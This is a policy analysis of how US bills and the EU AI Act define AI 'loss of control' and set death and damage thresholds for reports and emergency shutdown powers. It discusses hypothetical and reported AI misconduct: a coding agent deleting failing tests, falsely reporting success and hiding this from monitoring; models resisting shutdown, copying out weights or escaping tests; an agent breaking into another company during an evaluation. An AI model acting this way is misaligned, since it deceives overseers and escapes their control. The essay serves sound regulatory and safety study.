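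The Kill Switch Act's definition appears to derive from an earlier Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025. That bill, from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, listed seven alternative behaviors, including disobeying instructions, operating beyond the intended scope, changing safety constraints without permission and pursuing unintended goals. The Kill Switch Act keeps much of this wording but makes the unintended goal the central requirement, and its example of disobedience applies only in high-stakes settings. The 2025 bill's broad definition did little harm because the Department of Energy would have used it to estimate how likely such scenarios were, but a power to shut down models needs a narrower one.

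### Research definitions

Researchers disagree about how serious a failure must be to count as loss of control. As Stix and colleagues report, the International AI Safety Report of 2025 reserves the term for systems that operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". The Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities from the same year, uses almost the same wording. RAND, an American research institute, used a looser definition in its 2025 report on emergency preparedness, in which human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. Some other authors apply the term only to systems more intelligent than people.

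Whether control can be recovered matters most for emergency law, because an order to shut down a model is useful only if somebody can still shut it down. A trigger that required "no clear path to regaining control" would give the government its power only when that power would probably no longer work. RAND's definition suits this purpose better because the consequences need only be potentially catastrophic and control may still be recoverable. Officials would have to judge when oversight had become inadequate, but they could make that judgement in time to act.

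Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, tried to work out what researchers mean by "loss of control" from the scenarios they describe. They reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four leading definitions. Only 12 had enough detail to estimate the economic damage. Four of those ended in human extinction, and the others included engineered pandemics, a war, and failures of critical infrastructure.

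They compared the 12 scenarios by severity and persistence. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to stop the harm, both by preventing the AI system from doing more damage and by interrupting what it has already set in motion. If a hospital's dosing system starts giving overdoses, staff have to stop further doses and treat the patients who have already had one. A fault that staff can fix by unplugging the system might be severe, but it is not very persistent.

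This led the authors to distinguish three degrees:

- **Deviation** causes some harm or inconvenience and is fairly easy to contain.
- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage and is difficult to contain, perhaps at great cost, but containment is possible.
- **Strict loss of control** is as severe as possible and permanent, as with human extinction.

The paper does not count deviation as loss of control. It gives the example of OpenAI's agent Operator, which bought something for a user who had only asked it to find the cheapest option. On a literal reading of the EU code, the user had failed to direct the system reliably. It argues that the code's drafters cannot have meant to count such cases as loss of control, partly because a single unwanted purchase falls far short of a systemic risk.

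The boundary between deviation and bounded loss of control comes from the Strategic National Risk Assessment, a 2011 exercise in which the Department of Homeland Security and other American agencies identified the greatest threats to the country. The assessment set a threshold of $1 billion in losses for a cyberattack on data. Stix and colleagues adjusted this for inflation to about $1.4 billion, which scores 62 on their logarithmic scale from 0 for $1 of damage to 100 for $550 trillion. Each tenfold increase in damage adds about seven points, so the Kill Switch Act's $100 million would score 54.

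The three degrees are useful, but the evidence for the $1.4 billion floor is weak. The authors chose the highest economic threshold available, although the 2011 assessment used a lower one, $100 million, for cyberattacks on physical infrastructure, which are arguably a better match for many of the accidents people fear from AI. The cheapest of their 12 scenarios cost $30 billion, more than 20 times the floor, so the scenarios do not show that the line belongs at $1.4 billion rather than, say, $10 billion. People who write about the dangers of future AI naturally describe disasters, so the lack of small examples in their work does not prove that a small loss of control is a contradiction in terms.

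The paper also uses one economic estimate for both severity and persistence, so its chart cannot separate an expensive accident that ended in a minute from a cheaper one that nobody could stop. That difference is probably the most important one for a government deciding whether to issue an order. The paper acknowledges that money may be an imperfect measure, that its boundaries are inexact, and that control may be lost so gradually that nobody can say when it happened.

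Unlike Stix and colleagues, the voluntary federal guidance of October 2026 does not require an outside victim for a "control incident." Both approaches are defensible for their purposes, since the agencies wanted reports and Stix and colleagues wanted to help governments prepare for national emergencies. An emergency trigger has to fall somewhere between these two definitions.

### Whose intention counts

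Several of these definitions depend on what somebody intended, which is hard to establish. The developer who trains the model, the operator who builds a product on it, and the user who gives it tasks may want different things.

Suppose a phone company runs a customer-service agent and instructs it to tell callers, falsely, that they cannot have refunds. The developer has trained the model not to deceive customers, so the agent tells a caller that a refund is available. The developer intended this conduct, but the phone company did not. If the law covers conduct that at least one of them did not intend, the agent's honesty could count as loss of control. Covering only conduct that neither intended would avoid this, but would exclude harm that a criminal operator intended.

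One solution would be to put the developer's published rules first and count the operator's instructions only when they stay within those rules. The phone company's agent would then be under control, but an agent that helped a criminal operator break the developer's rules would not be. The U.S. House draft of the Kill Switch Act refers to the instructions of the developer or operator "as the case may be", which leaves conflicts between the two unresolved.

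"Unintended" can mean that something went against a person's intention or that the person had no intention either way. The second sense covers the particular sentences a chatbot writes, which nobody at the AI company intends and most of which do no harm. A trigger should therefore require the first sense, in which the system did something that the responsible person had forbidden or would obviously have refused to allow.

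A developer can also intend a result without intending the way a system achieves it. Adam Thierer's comment in Reason that the system in the Hugging Face attack did as directed is reasonable as a description of the task, which was to do well in a cybersecurity evaluation, but much less reasonable as a description of the method, because OpenAI had not asked its models to break into another company. Under a definition based on goals, the company can argue that the system pursued the goal it had set and that only the method was wrong.

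It would be easier to establish whether a system exceeded its permissions than whether it acted against its developer's intentions, because permissions leave records and a company can change its account of what it intended. A developer facing a shutdown might claim that it had meant its model to behave as it did, although victims could use that claim against it if they later sued. The AI Incident Reporting Act partly relies on permissions by listing unauthorised access to tools, systems and privileges.

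Permissions are only a partial test, because customers often give an agent far more access than it needs. An agent with full control of a company's files could delete all of them without exceeding its permissions. Stix and colleagues recommend giving systems only the permissions their task requires. If companies did this, a breach would be much better evidence that something had gone wrong.

### Goals, concealment and ordinary error

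Officials cannot observe a system's goal, so they would have to infer it from behaviour. They could look at whether the system tries a different route when somebody blocks the first, whether it stops when told to, and whether it behaves differently when nobody appears to be watching. None of these is conclusive. Retrying the same method is weak evidence of a goal, since even a simple file-copying program may retry a failed transfer fifty times. Trying several quite different methods is better evidence. Many agents also write out their reasoning as they work, which helps, but the written account may be incomplete.

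An emergency power probably should not depend on whether an AI system has a goal. Stix and colleagues write that loss of control can result from misalignment, where a system pursues something people do not want, or from what they call a "pure malfunction". If software controlling a power station ignores every command because it is stuck in a loop, the people nearby are in as much danger as if it were pursuing a goal. The Kill Switch Act's loss-of-control limb fits misalignment much better than malfunction. The EU's definition covers both, because in either case people have lost the ability to direct the system.

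Concealment is harder to define without referring to purpose. An agent that routinely clears temporary files may delete the only record of its own mistake. If it deletes only the records of its mistakes, concealment is a much more plausible explanation.

The AI Incident Reporting Act covers "behavior expressing that the model is attempting" to resist control. This wording seems to let a developer judge by what the model did, rather than by what it really wants. But it also covers some harmless behaviour. For example, if a user asked a chatbot to play a rogue computer in a story, the chatbot's lines would express an attempt to resist shutdown. Commerce could exclude fiction in its guidelines, and the bill directs it to avoid unnecessary ambiguity and undue burdens.

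A common failure of coding agents shows how much the details matter. Programmers write tests, small programs that check whether the main software works. Suppose a software company asks an agent to fix a fault and make all the tests pass. The agent cannot fix the fault, so it deletes the failing tests and reports success when the remaining ones pass.

This could be an ordinary error, if the agent wrongly concluded that the tests were outdated. It could also result from a badly specified task, because the agent did literally what the company asked. It starts to look like resistance to control only if the company had told the agent to leave the tests alone, and more so if the agent then hid the deletion from the company's monitoring software. The table assumes that each law covers the model, that the agent is in ordinary use, and that nobody suffers harm.

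| Text | Agent told only to make the tests pass | Agent told not to change the tests | Agent also hides the deletion from monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Only on a very broad reading | Arguable | Yes |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Probably not | Probably | Yes |
| FRONTIER Act | Probably not | Unclear | Unclear |
| SB 53 | No | No | No |
| EU code of practice | Only on a literal reading | Only on a literal reading | Only on a literal reading |

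Under the Kill Switch Act, the agent's forbidden deletion would more clearly count as a loss of control if the software ran a power grid. If the software were a game, officials would have to show that the agent was pursuing an unintended goal, unless it had also hidden the deletion from a monitoring mechanism.

The AI Incident Reporting Act is easier to satisfy, because the tests check the agent's work and deleting them against instructions is probably an attempt to evade a safeguard. Even the agent told only to make the tests pass might be covered by the bill if it knew that its report of success would mislead the company.

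The FRONTIER Act's deception provision would not apply to the hidden deletion, because the agent deceived a customer rather than its developer, and catastrophic risk did not increase. Whether the Act covers the deletion would depend entirely on the undefined phrase "loss of control". SB 53 excludes all three versions because nobody was hurt and the risk of catastrophe did not increase.

The research definitions mostly lead to the same result as SB 53. The company can restore the tests from a backup, so it has a clear path to regaining control, and the consequences are not potentially catastrophic in RAND's sense. Stix and colleagues would class every version as deviation.

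The main argument for a severity floor is that minor incidents could be very frequent. If coding agents carried out a million tasks a day and one in 10,000 ended with a forbidden deletion, there would be 100 incidents every day. A reporting system could handle these in batches. But if each one triggered an emergency power, officials could use that power without an emergency and choose which company to act against. Stix and colleagues also worry that a loose definition would encourage people to raise false alarms and make the public sceptical of the real danger.

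A floor measured in money or deaths would solve this problem but bring back the delay that a conduct trigger is supposed to avoid. It would be better to measure persistence directly. If an engineer restores the tests and tells the agent to stop, and it does, the company still has control. If the agent keeps deleting tests after a clear instruction and a second attempt to stop it, the company has lost control of that agent, even if the software is only a game. The government might decide that an incident involving a game did not justify an order, but the incident would still meet the definition of loss of control.

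This test would fail when a system does enormous damage before anyone can tell it to stop. A separate rule for high-stakes settings could cover many of these cases. Stix and colleagues suggest critical national infrastructure, military uses, and AI research and development as examples, and a list like that would make the Kill Switch Act's "high-stakes context" less vague.

### Whether tests should count

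Developers run tests to provoke bad behaviour, and a test has worked when the model misbehaves. They may tell a model that someone is about to replace it and see whether it resists, or leave a password somewhere the model should not look. If every such result were a covered incident, a careful developer would have far more incidents than a careless one, and could improve its record by testing less or making the tests easier.

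There does not seem to be good direct evidence about how much the prospect of a shutdown would deter testing. The closest evidence comes from research on incident reporting. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, examined nine safety-critical industries and concluded that reporting systems rarely combine learning from incidents with punishing those responsible. The prospect of a fine can deter voluntary reports. The prospect of a shutdown might deter testing in a similar way, though developers also have commercial and legal reasons to find faults before their customers do. The protections in the AI Incident Reporting Act would reduce the fear of lawsuits but not remove the fear of a shutdown order.

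The argument against excluding incidents that happen during testing is that tests can be dangerous. Developers test their most capable models before release, sometimes without the safeguards in customers' versions. If a model leaves the test environment and damages other people's computers, the harm to them is the same as it would be outside a test. An exclusion also gives developers a reason to describe more of their work as testing. For example, a company could release a model early to 500 customers, ask them to fill in a weekly questionnaire, and call the release structured testing.

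The three federal bills exclude very different amounts:

| Bill | What the exclusion covers | What remains covered |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | All four limbs, during "red-teaming or other structured testing" | Nothing that happens during the testing |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Resistance to control, under three conditions, and some attempts to transfer model weights in a testing environment | Theft of weights by outsiders and dangerous capabilities |
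| FRONTIER Act | Deception, during an evaluation designed to elicit it | Loss of control and unauthorised access to weights |

The Kill Switch Act's exclusion is considerably broader than the others, partly because the Act does not define "other structured testing." Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* concluded that an event identical to the Hugging Face attack would apparently not trigger the emergency power.

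The AI Incident Reporting Act's exclusion for resistance is much more careful. It applies only if an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour was its sole cause, the model was not in production deployment, and the behaviour does not indicate that the model would do something similar in deployment. A model that unexpectedly deceived its evaluators during an ordinary coding test would remain reportable, because nobody had designed the test to elicit deception. Under the third condition, a test in which a coding agent deleted files against instructions would also be reportable if there was good reason to think the agent would do the same for customers.

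The bill's wording on model weights is less clear. It covers a model that attempts to copy out weights "or otherwise facilitate unauthorized transfer" of them "outside of a testing environment". The last phrase may exclude attempts a model makes during a test, or it may describe where the weights would end up. On the second reading, a model's attempt to send its weights out of a testing environment would be reportable, which seems the more sensible result.

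The FRONTIER Act's exclusion affects the fewest kinds of incident because it applies only to deception. For deception, it is broader than the AI Incident Reporting Act's exclusion, because it applies whether or not the model would also deceive people in deployment. An escape from a test would probably be reportable as a loss of control, whatever the developer had designed the test to do, but a developer could dispute this because the Act does not define the term. The sponsors could settle the question by stating that loss of control includes any unauthorised departure from a test environment.

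A broad exclusion for testing is easier to justify for an emergency order than for a report. The government has little reason to shut down a public service because a model misbehaved in a sealed laboratory, but it may well want to know about the misbehaviour. The Kill Switch Act uses one definition for both, so excluding tests from emergency orders also keeps their results out of the reports.

The drafters could separate these by making the exclusion depend on where the effects occur. Conduct whose effects stayed inside the test environment could not lead to an order, but conduct that reached anyone else's systems could, even during an evaluation. This would give developers a reason to build stronger test environments without discouraging them from running tests inside them. The government still could not issue an order about a model that was visibly trying to get out but had not yet succeeded.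 A duty to report serious attempts within a day or two would at least let officials know about the danger before the model reached anyone else's systems.

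## The death and damage figures in AI laws and bills

Most American laws and bills on frontier AI describe a catastrophe as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. The AI Kill Switch Act uses much lower figures, 10 deaths or $100 million in damage. Most of these numbers come from a few state bills of 2024 and 2025, and the drafters published very little about how they chose them.

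### How the figures spread

California's SB 1047, vetoed in 2024, set a damage threshold of $500 million but gave no number for "mass casualties". The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047* analysis summarises an early version, which defined "hazardous capabilities" as those that would make certain disasters significantly easier to cause. These included a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack with mass casualties, a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage, and autonomous conduct that did the same amount of damage and would be a crime if a person did it. The bill the legislature passed used the term "critical harm" instead, and Inside Global Tech, a legal blog, gives its damage threshold as $500 million too.

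In 2025 several state bills used a new pair of figures, 100 people and $1 billion. Illinois's HB 3506 covered a risk of death or serious injury to more than 100 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage to "rights in money or property". The July 2025 version of California's SB 53 had almost the same wording, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. When the legislature first passed New York's RAISE Act, the threshold was 100 or more people or at least $1 billion, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The similarities suggest that the drafters worked from a common template.

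California then halved the casualty figure. By 5 September 2025, SB 53 referred to more than 50 people, and the enacted text, reproduced in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025), kept that figure. The change broadened the definition, which is a little surprising because legislators were otherwise weakening the bill, for instance by lowering the maximum penalty and adding exemptions. The September analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection appears to give no reason for the change.

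Other legislatures copied the new figure. New York amended the RAISE Act at the last minute in December 2025 to bring it closer to SB 53, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) still listed the definition of harm among the critical differences. A further amendment removed most of that difference by the end of March 2026. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, quotes the new wording, which sets the threshold at more than 50 people or more than $1 billion. Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls its definition of catastrophic risk "virtually identical" to those in SB 53 and the RAISE Act.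 The New York and Illinois laws both take effect on 1 January 2027.

The same figures then appeared in federal proposals. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft whose sections on frontier models borrowed heavily from the state laws, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The following month, Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, which uses California's two figures. Anthropic's draft AEGIS Act also uses them, and Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* reports that the draft mirrors language in SB 53.

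Five texts therefore use the same figures, 50 people and $1 billion. This is weak evidence that the figures are right, because those in the later four seem to come, directly or indirectly, from the first.

### The reasons for the numbers

SB 53's drafters explained which kinds of event should count. After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom convened a working group, which advised legislators to focus on "marginal risk", the danger that AI adds to what society already accepts from older technology. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection gives the example that a search engine might lead someone to research on deadly pathogens, while a frontier model could put that research together and guide the person in making a new one. This reasoning supports the law's focus on weapons, autonomous crime and models that evade control, and its exemption for information that is already public.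 It doesn't support any particular death or damage figure, because a model that helped someone kill 20 people would also have added to the existing danger.

New York and Illinois had an understandable reason to match California's figures, since developers can then follow one definition instead of three. But any shared figures, such as 30 people or $400 million, would have served that purpose equally well.

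There also seems to be no published reason for the AI Kill Switch Act's thresholds of 10 deaths and $100 million. Congressman Ted Lieu's office emphasised that the government's tools should match the severity of the incident, which makes a low threshold easier to accept but does not explain these figures. The $100 million matches the 2011 federal risk assessment's threshold for cyberattacks on physical infrastructure, but there is no sign that the drafters took it from there.

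Officials will find it hard to correct the figures later. The U.S. House draft would let the Commerce Department raise the FRONTIER Act's thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, and would require it to take inflation into account, but would not let it change the casualty and damage figures. SB 53 directs California's technology department to recommend updates to the definitions of models and developers, but that instruction does not mention the definition of catastrophic risk. If prices rise by 3 per cent a year, $1 billion in ten years will buy what about $740 million buys today, so the damage threshold will gradually become easier to meet while the casualty threshold stays the same.

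### What each threshold sets off

The table includes the European Union's AI Act for contrast. "Casualties" means people killed or seriously injured unless the cell says otherwise.

| Text | Casualty figure | Money figure | What the money figure counts | What the threshold sets off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California, vetoed) | "Mass casualties", with no number | At least $500 million | Damage from specified causes, such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure | Safety duties, a ban on releasing models with an unreasonable risk, incident reports |
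| SB 53 (California, in force) | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | Damage to or loss of property, excluding share value | Risk planning and disclosure; a report if the harm happens |
| RAISE Act as first passed (New York) | 100 or more | At least $1 billion | Damages from specified causes | A ban on deploying models with an unreasonable risk |
| RAISE Act as amended (from 2027) | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | Damage to or loss of property | Disclosure and reporting |
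| SB 315 (Illinois, from 2027) | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | Property damage | Disclosure, reporting and independent audits |
| FRONTIER Act (federal bill) | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | Damage to or loss of property, including intangible property but not share value | Risk planning, audits and reports; suspension or restriction if the risk is imminent |
| AEGIS Act (Anthropic's private draft) | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | "Damages", according to press reports | Commerce may ask a judge to suspend a model if the risk is imminent |
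| AI Kill Switch Act (federal bill) | At least 10 deaths | At least $100 million | "Economic damages", which the bill does not define | A report and possibly an emergency order |
| EU AI Act | One death, or serious harm to one person's health | None | "Serious harm to property or the environment" | A report and an investigation |

SB 53 and the AEGIS Act use the same figure for very different purposes. In SB 53 it mainly determines which dangers developers write about in their safety plans. It also limits which employee warnings the law protects as warnings about catastrophic risk. If an engineer warned that a model could kill 30 people, that protection would not apply, though other laws might protect the engineer. The AEGIS Act would use the figure to limit when the government could stop a model.

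The original RAISE Act used its threshold in a third way, to help decide whether a model could be released. It barred developers from deploying a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Cooley explains that the amended law dropped this ban and an audit requirement. New York halved the casualty figure but also made the consequences much milder, so the amended law is stricter only in that figure.

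A bill can also use a harm threshold to protect developers from lawsuits. The *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (SB 3444), a separate bill in the Illinois General Assembly, defines critical harm as the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion in damage. A developer would not be liable for critical harm unless the developer caused it intentionally or recklessly, according to the bill's text as quoted in *OpenAI Backs Bill Shielding AI Firms From Liability in Mass-harm Scenarios*, an article in the right-wing magazine The New American. The developer would also have to publish certain safety documents.

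If a developer's carelessness led to 99 deaths and less than $1 billion in damage, the families could sue for negligence. If 100 people died, the liability shield could block those lawsuits. A higher threshold would therefore help victims, because fewer disasters would qualify for the shield, whereas high thresholds usually help developers by limiting when the government may act.

### The European definition

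The EU's AI Act, by contrast, sets no minimum sum for damage, and one death is enough to qualify as a "serious incident". The Act defines that term as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to a person's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

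If a hospital's AI system gave one patient a fatal dose, that would be a serious incident in Europe, but it would fall far below all the American figures. Much of this gap comes from the different legal consequences rather than from how much each side values safety. The European definition mainly determines what companies must report. Once the rules for high-risk systems apply, a provider will have 10 days to report a death, and the national authority will then have seven days to take appropriate measures. These could include withdrawing the product, but only if it presents a serious risk. The European Commission can separately restrict or withdraw general-purpose models, and that power has no casualty figure either.

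"Serious harm to property" has the weakness that its threshold is unclear. A company that loses $300,000 worth of stock may consider the loss serious, and its AI supplier may not. This matters less when the threshold triggers a report than it would if it triggered a shutdown, because a company in doubt can report the incident anyway.

### Counting deaths and injuries

The Kill Switch Act counts only deaths in its casualty figure, while California and the texts that follow it also count serious injuries. Many summaries omit the injuries, including the title of the Tom's Hardware article *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths* and the California committee's own synopsis of SB 53, which refers to "more than 50 deaths".

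Omitting injuries matters because most disasters injure more people than they kill. In 1995 the Aum Shinrikyo cult released sarin, a nerve agent, on the Tokyo subway, killing 14 people and severely injuring about 50. If a frontier model had given the cult the kind of expert help that SB 53 describes, the attack would have met California's casualty figure, though the deaths alone would have fallen far short of 50. It would also have met the Kill Switch Act's figure of 10 deaths.

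The Kill Switch Act's casualty threshold can be harder to meet than those in SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act. Suppose a model with no human supervision attacks a chemical plant's computers and causes a leak that permanently damages the lungs of 60 workers but kills nobody. The leak would meet the casualty thresholds in SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act but not the one in the Kill Switch Act. DHS would have to rely on the Kill Switch Act's monetary threshold or on one of its criteria that require no harm.

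Injuries are much harder to count than deaths because somebody has to decide which ones are serious. The FRONTIER Act does not define "serious". Permanent lung damage surely qualifies and a sprained ankle surely does not, but people could disagree about a broken wrist or a month of severe anxiety. A good compromise for the Kill Switch Act might be to count injuries that are permanent or need intensive care, which hospitals can usually identify within days.

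### Counting money

"Economic damages" is a much broader term than "property damage". If a fire destroys a shop, the loss of the building and stock counts as both. If a power cut closes the shop for a week without breaking anything, the lost sales are economic damages but not property damage.

The U.S. House of Representatives draft of the Kill Switch Act does not define "economic damages", but the phrase has a fairly settled meaning in American lawsuits. California's Civil Code, for example, uses it for verifiable monetary losses, including medical expenses, lost earnings, repairs and lost business. A state's definition would not bind DHS, but a court would probably start from a similar one. Injuries would then count indirectly, through the monetary losses they cause. If the chemical leak cost each of the 60 workers $2 million in treatment and lost wages, the total would be $120 million,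 which would meet the bill's money figure even if no one died.

The California and FRONTIER definitions require damage to property or loss of it. The FRONTIER Act adds that property may be intangible, which would include data, software, patents and trade secrets. If a model published a drug company's secret formula, the company might lose a trade secret worth $2 billion without any physical damage. SB 53 probably covers intangible property too, because it expressly excludes loss in the value of shares. Shares are intangible, so there would have been little need to exclude them if only physical property counted.

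Share prices are worth excluding because they can fall sharply after a minor error. In February 2023 Google's chatbot Bard made a mistake about a space telescope in an advertisement, and Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value that day. If that loss counted as economic damage, it would have been about a thousand times the Kill Switch Act's threshold. A court would probably avoid that result, but the drafters could rule it out by copying the exclusion in the FRONTIER Act.

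### One outage under several tests

The CrowdStrike outage of 19 July 2024 shows how much these units matter. The security company distributed a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed operations. The insurer Parametrix estimated that Fortune 500 companies, excluding Microsoft, directly lost $5.4 billion. AI did not cause the outage, but suppose a coding agent built on a frontier model had written and released the same update by mistake.

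The loss would be 54 times the Kill Switch Act's monetary threshold. Because nobody intended the crash, the harm criterion would apply if the model and its provider were covered.

The same outage would probably not qualify under SB 53 either. Much of the $5.4 billion was lost revenue and extra work, and most of the computers ran normally again once staff had removed the faulty file, so the damage to property may have been well below the required $1 billion. SB 53 also requires the harm to come from expert help with certain weapons, a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evasion of control. An honest mistake in an update is none of these.

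The FRONTIER Act's reference to intangible property would help a little with the first problem. Corrupted data would count, and an airline could argue that it had lost valuable contracts with its passengers. But courts do not usually treat expected income from unsold tickets as property. The second problem would remain, because the bill has a similar list of conduct. Based on press reports, the AEGIS Act would exclude the outage for the same reason, even if its term "damages" includes lost revenue.

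The European definition of a serious incident does not depend on a damage figure. The disruption was serious but perhaps not irreversible, so the part of the definition on critical infrastructure might not apply. But if one patient had died because a hospital could not operate, the outage could count as a serious incident.

The size of the loss also depends on who measures it and when. Parametrix estimated that insurance would cover only 10 to 20 per cent of the $5.4 billion, or $540 million to $1.08 billion. An official who used insured losses might therefore conclude that even a general threshold of $1 billion had not been met. The estimate appeared five days after the outage, when most affected companies were already working again. A government that waited for a reliable figure would often act too late for an order to help. The Kill Switch Act could deal with this by allowing DHS to act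 on a reasonable early estimate.

### Comparing deaths with dollars

Each pair of figures implies an exchange rate between deaths and money. U.S. federal agencies already use one, the value of a statistical life, to decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. It is based on what people will pay to reduce small risks. If 100,000 people would each pay $135 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, the group would pay $13.5 million to prevent one expected death. Federal agencies currently use values of about $13 million to $14 million.

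At that rate, the Kill Switch Act's 10 deaths are worth about $130 million to $140 million, fairly close to its damage figure of $100 million. The 50 deaths in California's SB 53 are worth about $650 million to $700 million, somewhat less than its $1 billion. The death thresholds would match the damage figures at seven or eight deaths for the Kill Switch Act and 71 to 77 for SB 53.

Both pairs are fairly consistent, even though nobody seems to have calculated them this way. California's earlier version, with 100 people and $1 billion, implied $10 million per death. The final version halved the casualty figure, which raised the implied value to about $20 million. The official value is roughly in the middle, so the change did not bring California noticeably closer to it.

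The comparison works much less well for injuries. SB 53 treats a serious injury as equal to a death, but the Department of Transportation values an injury it classes as serious at about a tenth of a death. On that scale, 51 serious injuries and no deaths would be valued at only about $70 million, yet they would meet the same threshold as $1 billion in damage. The threshold may still be reasonable, since a legislature may care more about injuries than about property, or may want to avoid waiting for doctors to find out which patients will survive.

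A bigger problem is that the texts do not count deaths and property damage together. Suppose an attack kills 40 people and destroys $900 million in property. At the official rate, the total harm is worth about $1.4 billion, but the attack meets neither of California's figures. An attack that destroyed $1.01 billion in property and hurt nobody would qualify. The Kill Switch Act has the same gap, because nine deaths and $90 million in damage would not be enough. Legislators could close it with a combined test, under which 60 per cent of one figure and 40 per cent of the other would suffice. The test would be a little more complicated, but the law would not have to state what a life is worth.

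### The argument over the AEGIS Act

These figures attracted little public attention while they mostly governed safety plans. They attracted more in October 2026, when news broke that Anthropic wanted to use them to limit the government's power to stop a model. Critics including Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, thought the threshold was too high. Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) reports harsher complaints that the draft would let technology firms dictate "acceptable body counts" and put a price on human life.

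That last complaint is partly unfair. The AEGIS Act would not require anyone to die first, because its figures describe foreseeable and imminent harm. Any law with a severity threshold must also exclude some harm. The critics have a stronger argument that this threshold excludes too much. The government could not use the power if a model had a 90 per cent chance of killing 40 people next week, because 40 deaths is below the threshold of 51. It perhaps could if the chance were 1 per cent and the number killed would be 200, although the expected number of deaths would be 2 instead of 36.

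A high threshold is also harder to prove. Officials who discover that a model has escaped its developer's control may have good reason to think it is dangerous but little idea whether it will harm 5 people or 500. Under the AEGIS Act, they would have to persuade a judge that the larger number was foreseeable.

Anthony Cimino defended the draft on the grounds that its thresholds copy California law and that it leaves other remedies intact. The figures do match, which is slightly awkward for Encode, since the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists it as one of SB 53's sponsors. Anthropic also supported SB 53. Encode's positions are consistent, though, because too high a threshold in a planning law only means that developers write less about smaller dangers, while in an emergency power it may leave the government unable to stop them.

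The AEGIS Act also seems to copy only part of California's law, SB 53. According to CNA, it would cover only risks from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's controls. SB 53 also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, as well as murder, assault, extortion and theft by a model acting without meaningful human oversight. A chemical attack like the one in Tokyo, if planned with a model's help, would fall within California's definition but apparently outside Anthropic's, even if it killed 500 people, and lowering the death and damage figures would not change that.

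CNA reports that Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called Anthropic's proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Both have the same casualty and damage figures, so the proposal must be weaker in some other way, likely because of its shorter list of dangers or its requirement for a judge's approval.

Cimino's second point is harder to assess because Anthropic has not published the text. Presumably, victims could still sue and prosecutors could still bring charges. Tech Times UK cautions against assuming that the government would lose all its other legal means of responding. But lawsuits and prosecutions mostly come after the harm, and the critics are worried about whether the government could stop a model before it causes harm. The draft reportedly forbids every federal agency except Commerce from suspending the development, deployment or internal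 use of a model, and Commerce would have to go to court to do so.

Lawfare described the export controls of June 2026 as a "global kill switch" in practice. Whether Commerce could impose them again would depend on how the AEGIS Act classified them. If the Act treated them as a restriction on exports, Cimino is right that an important, though clumsy, remedy would survive. If it treated them as a suspension without a judge's approval, the 50-person threshold would apply to nearly everything the federal government could do in an emergency.

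### The case against lower figures

Lawmakers could answer the critics by lowering the figures, perhaps to those in the Kill Switch Act. The main objection is that ordinary accidents would then meet them. In February 2017 an Amazon engineer mistyped a command and disabled much of the company's cloud storage for about four hours. The risk-modelling firm Cyence estimated that the outage cost companies in the S&P 500 $150 million. If an AI agent covered by the Kill Switch Act had typed the command, that loss would have been enough for a covered incident. Yet a government order would have been pointless, because Amazon fixed the problem the same afternoon.

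As companies give AI agents more of this work, agents will make more of these mistakes, including many that people would otherwise have made. The figures don't account for this or for lives saved. Suppose hospitals across the country use an AI system to detect sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. In a year, it saves 300 patients but misses 12 whom a doctor would have caught, and they die. The system may well have caused more than 10 deaths, but shutting it down would lead to far more deaths than it would prevent.

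This objection is weaker under the Kill Switch Act, because DHS does not have to issue an order and any order must be proportionate. A sensible official would leave the sepsis system running and ask the developer to fix the fault. But this relies on the official's judgement, which a numerical threshold is supposed to limit.

Three of the Kill Switch Act's four tests for a covered incident require no harm, so raising the bill's figures to California's level would make little difference in the case of a model that resists shutdown. PolicyRisk's *HR 9917*, a summary of the bill, mentions only the figures when it describes covered incidents. Under the AEGIS Act, the government would have to show that more than 50 people or $1 billion were at risk, even when a model has evaded its developer's controls.

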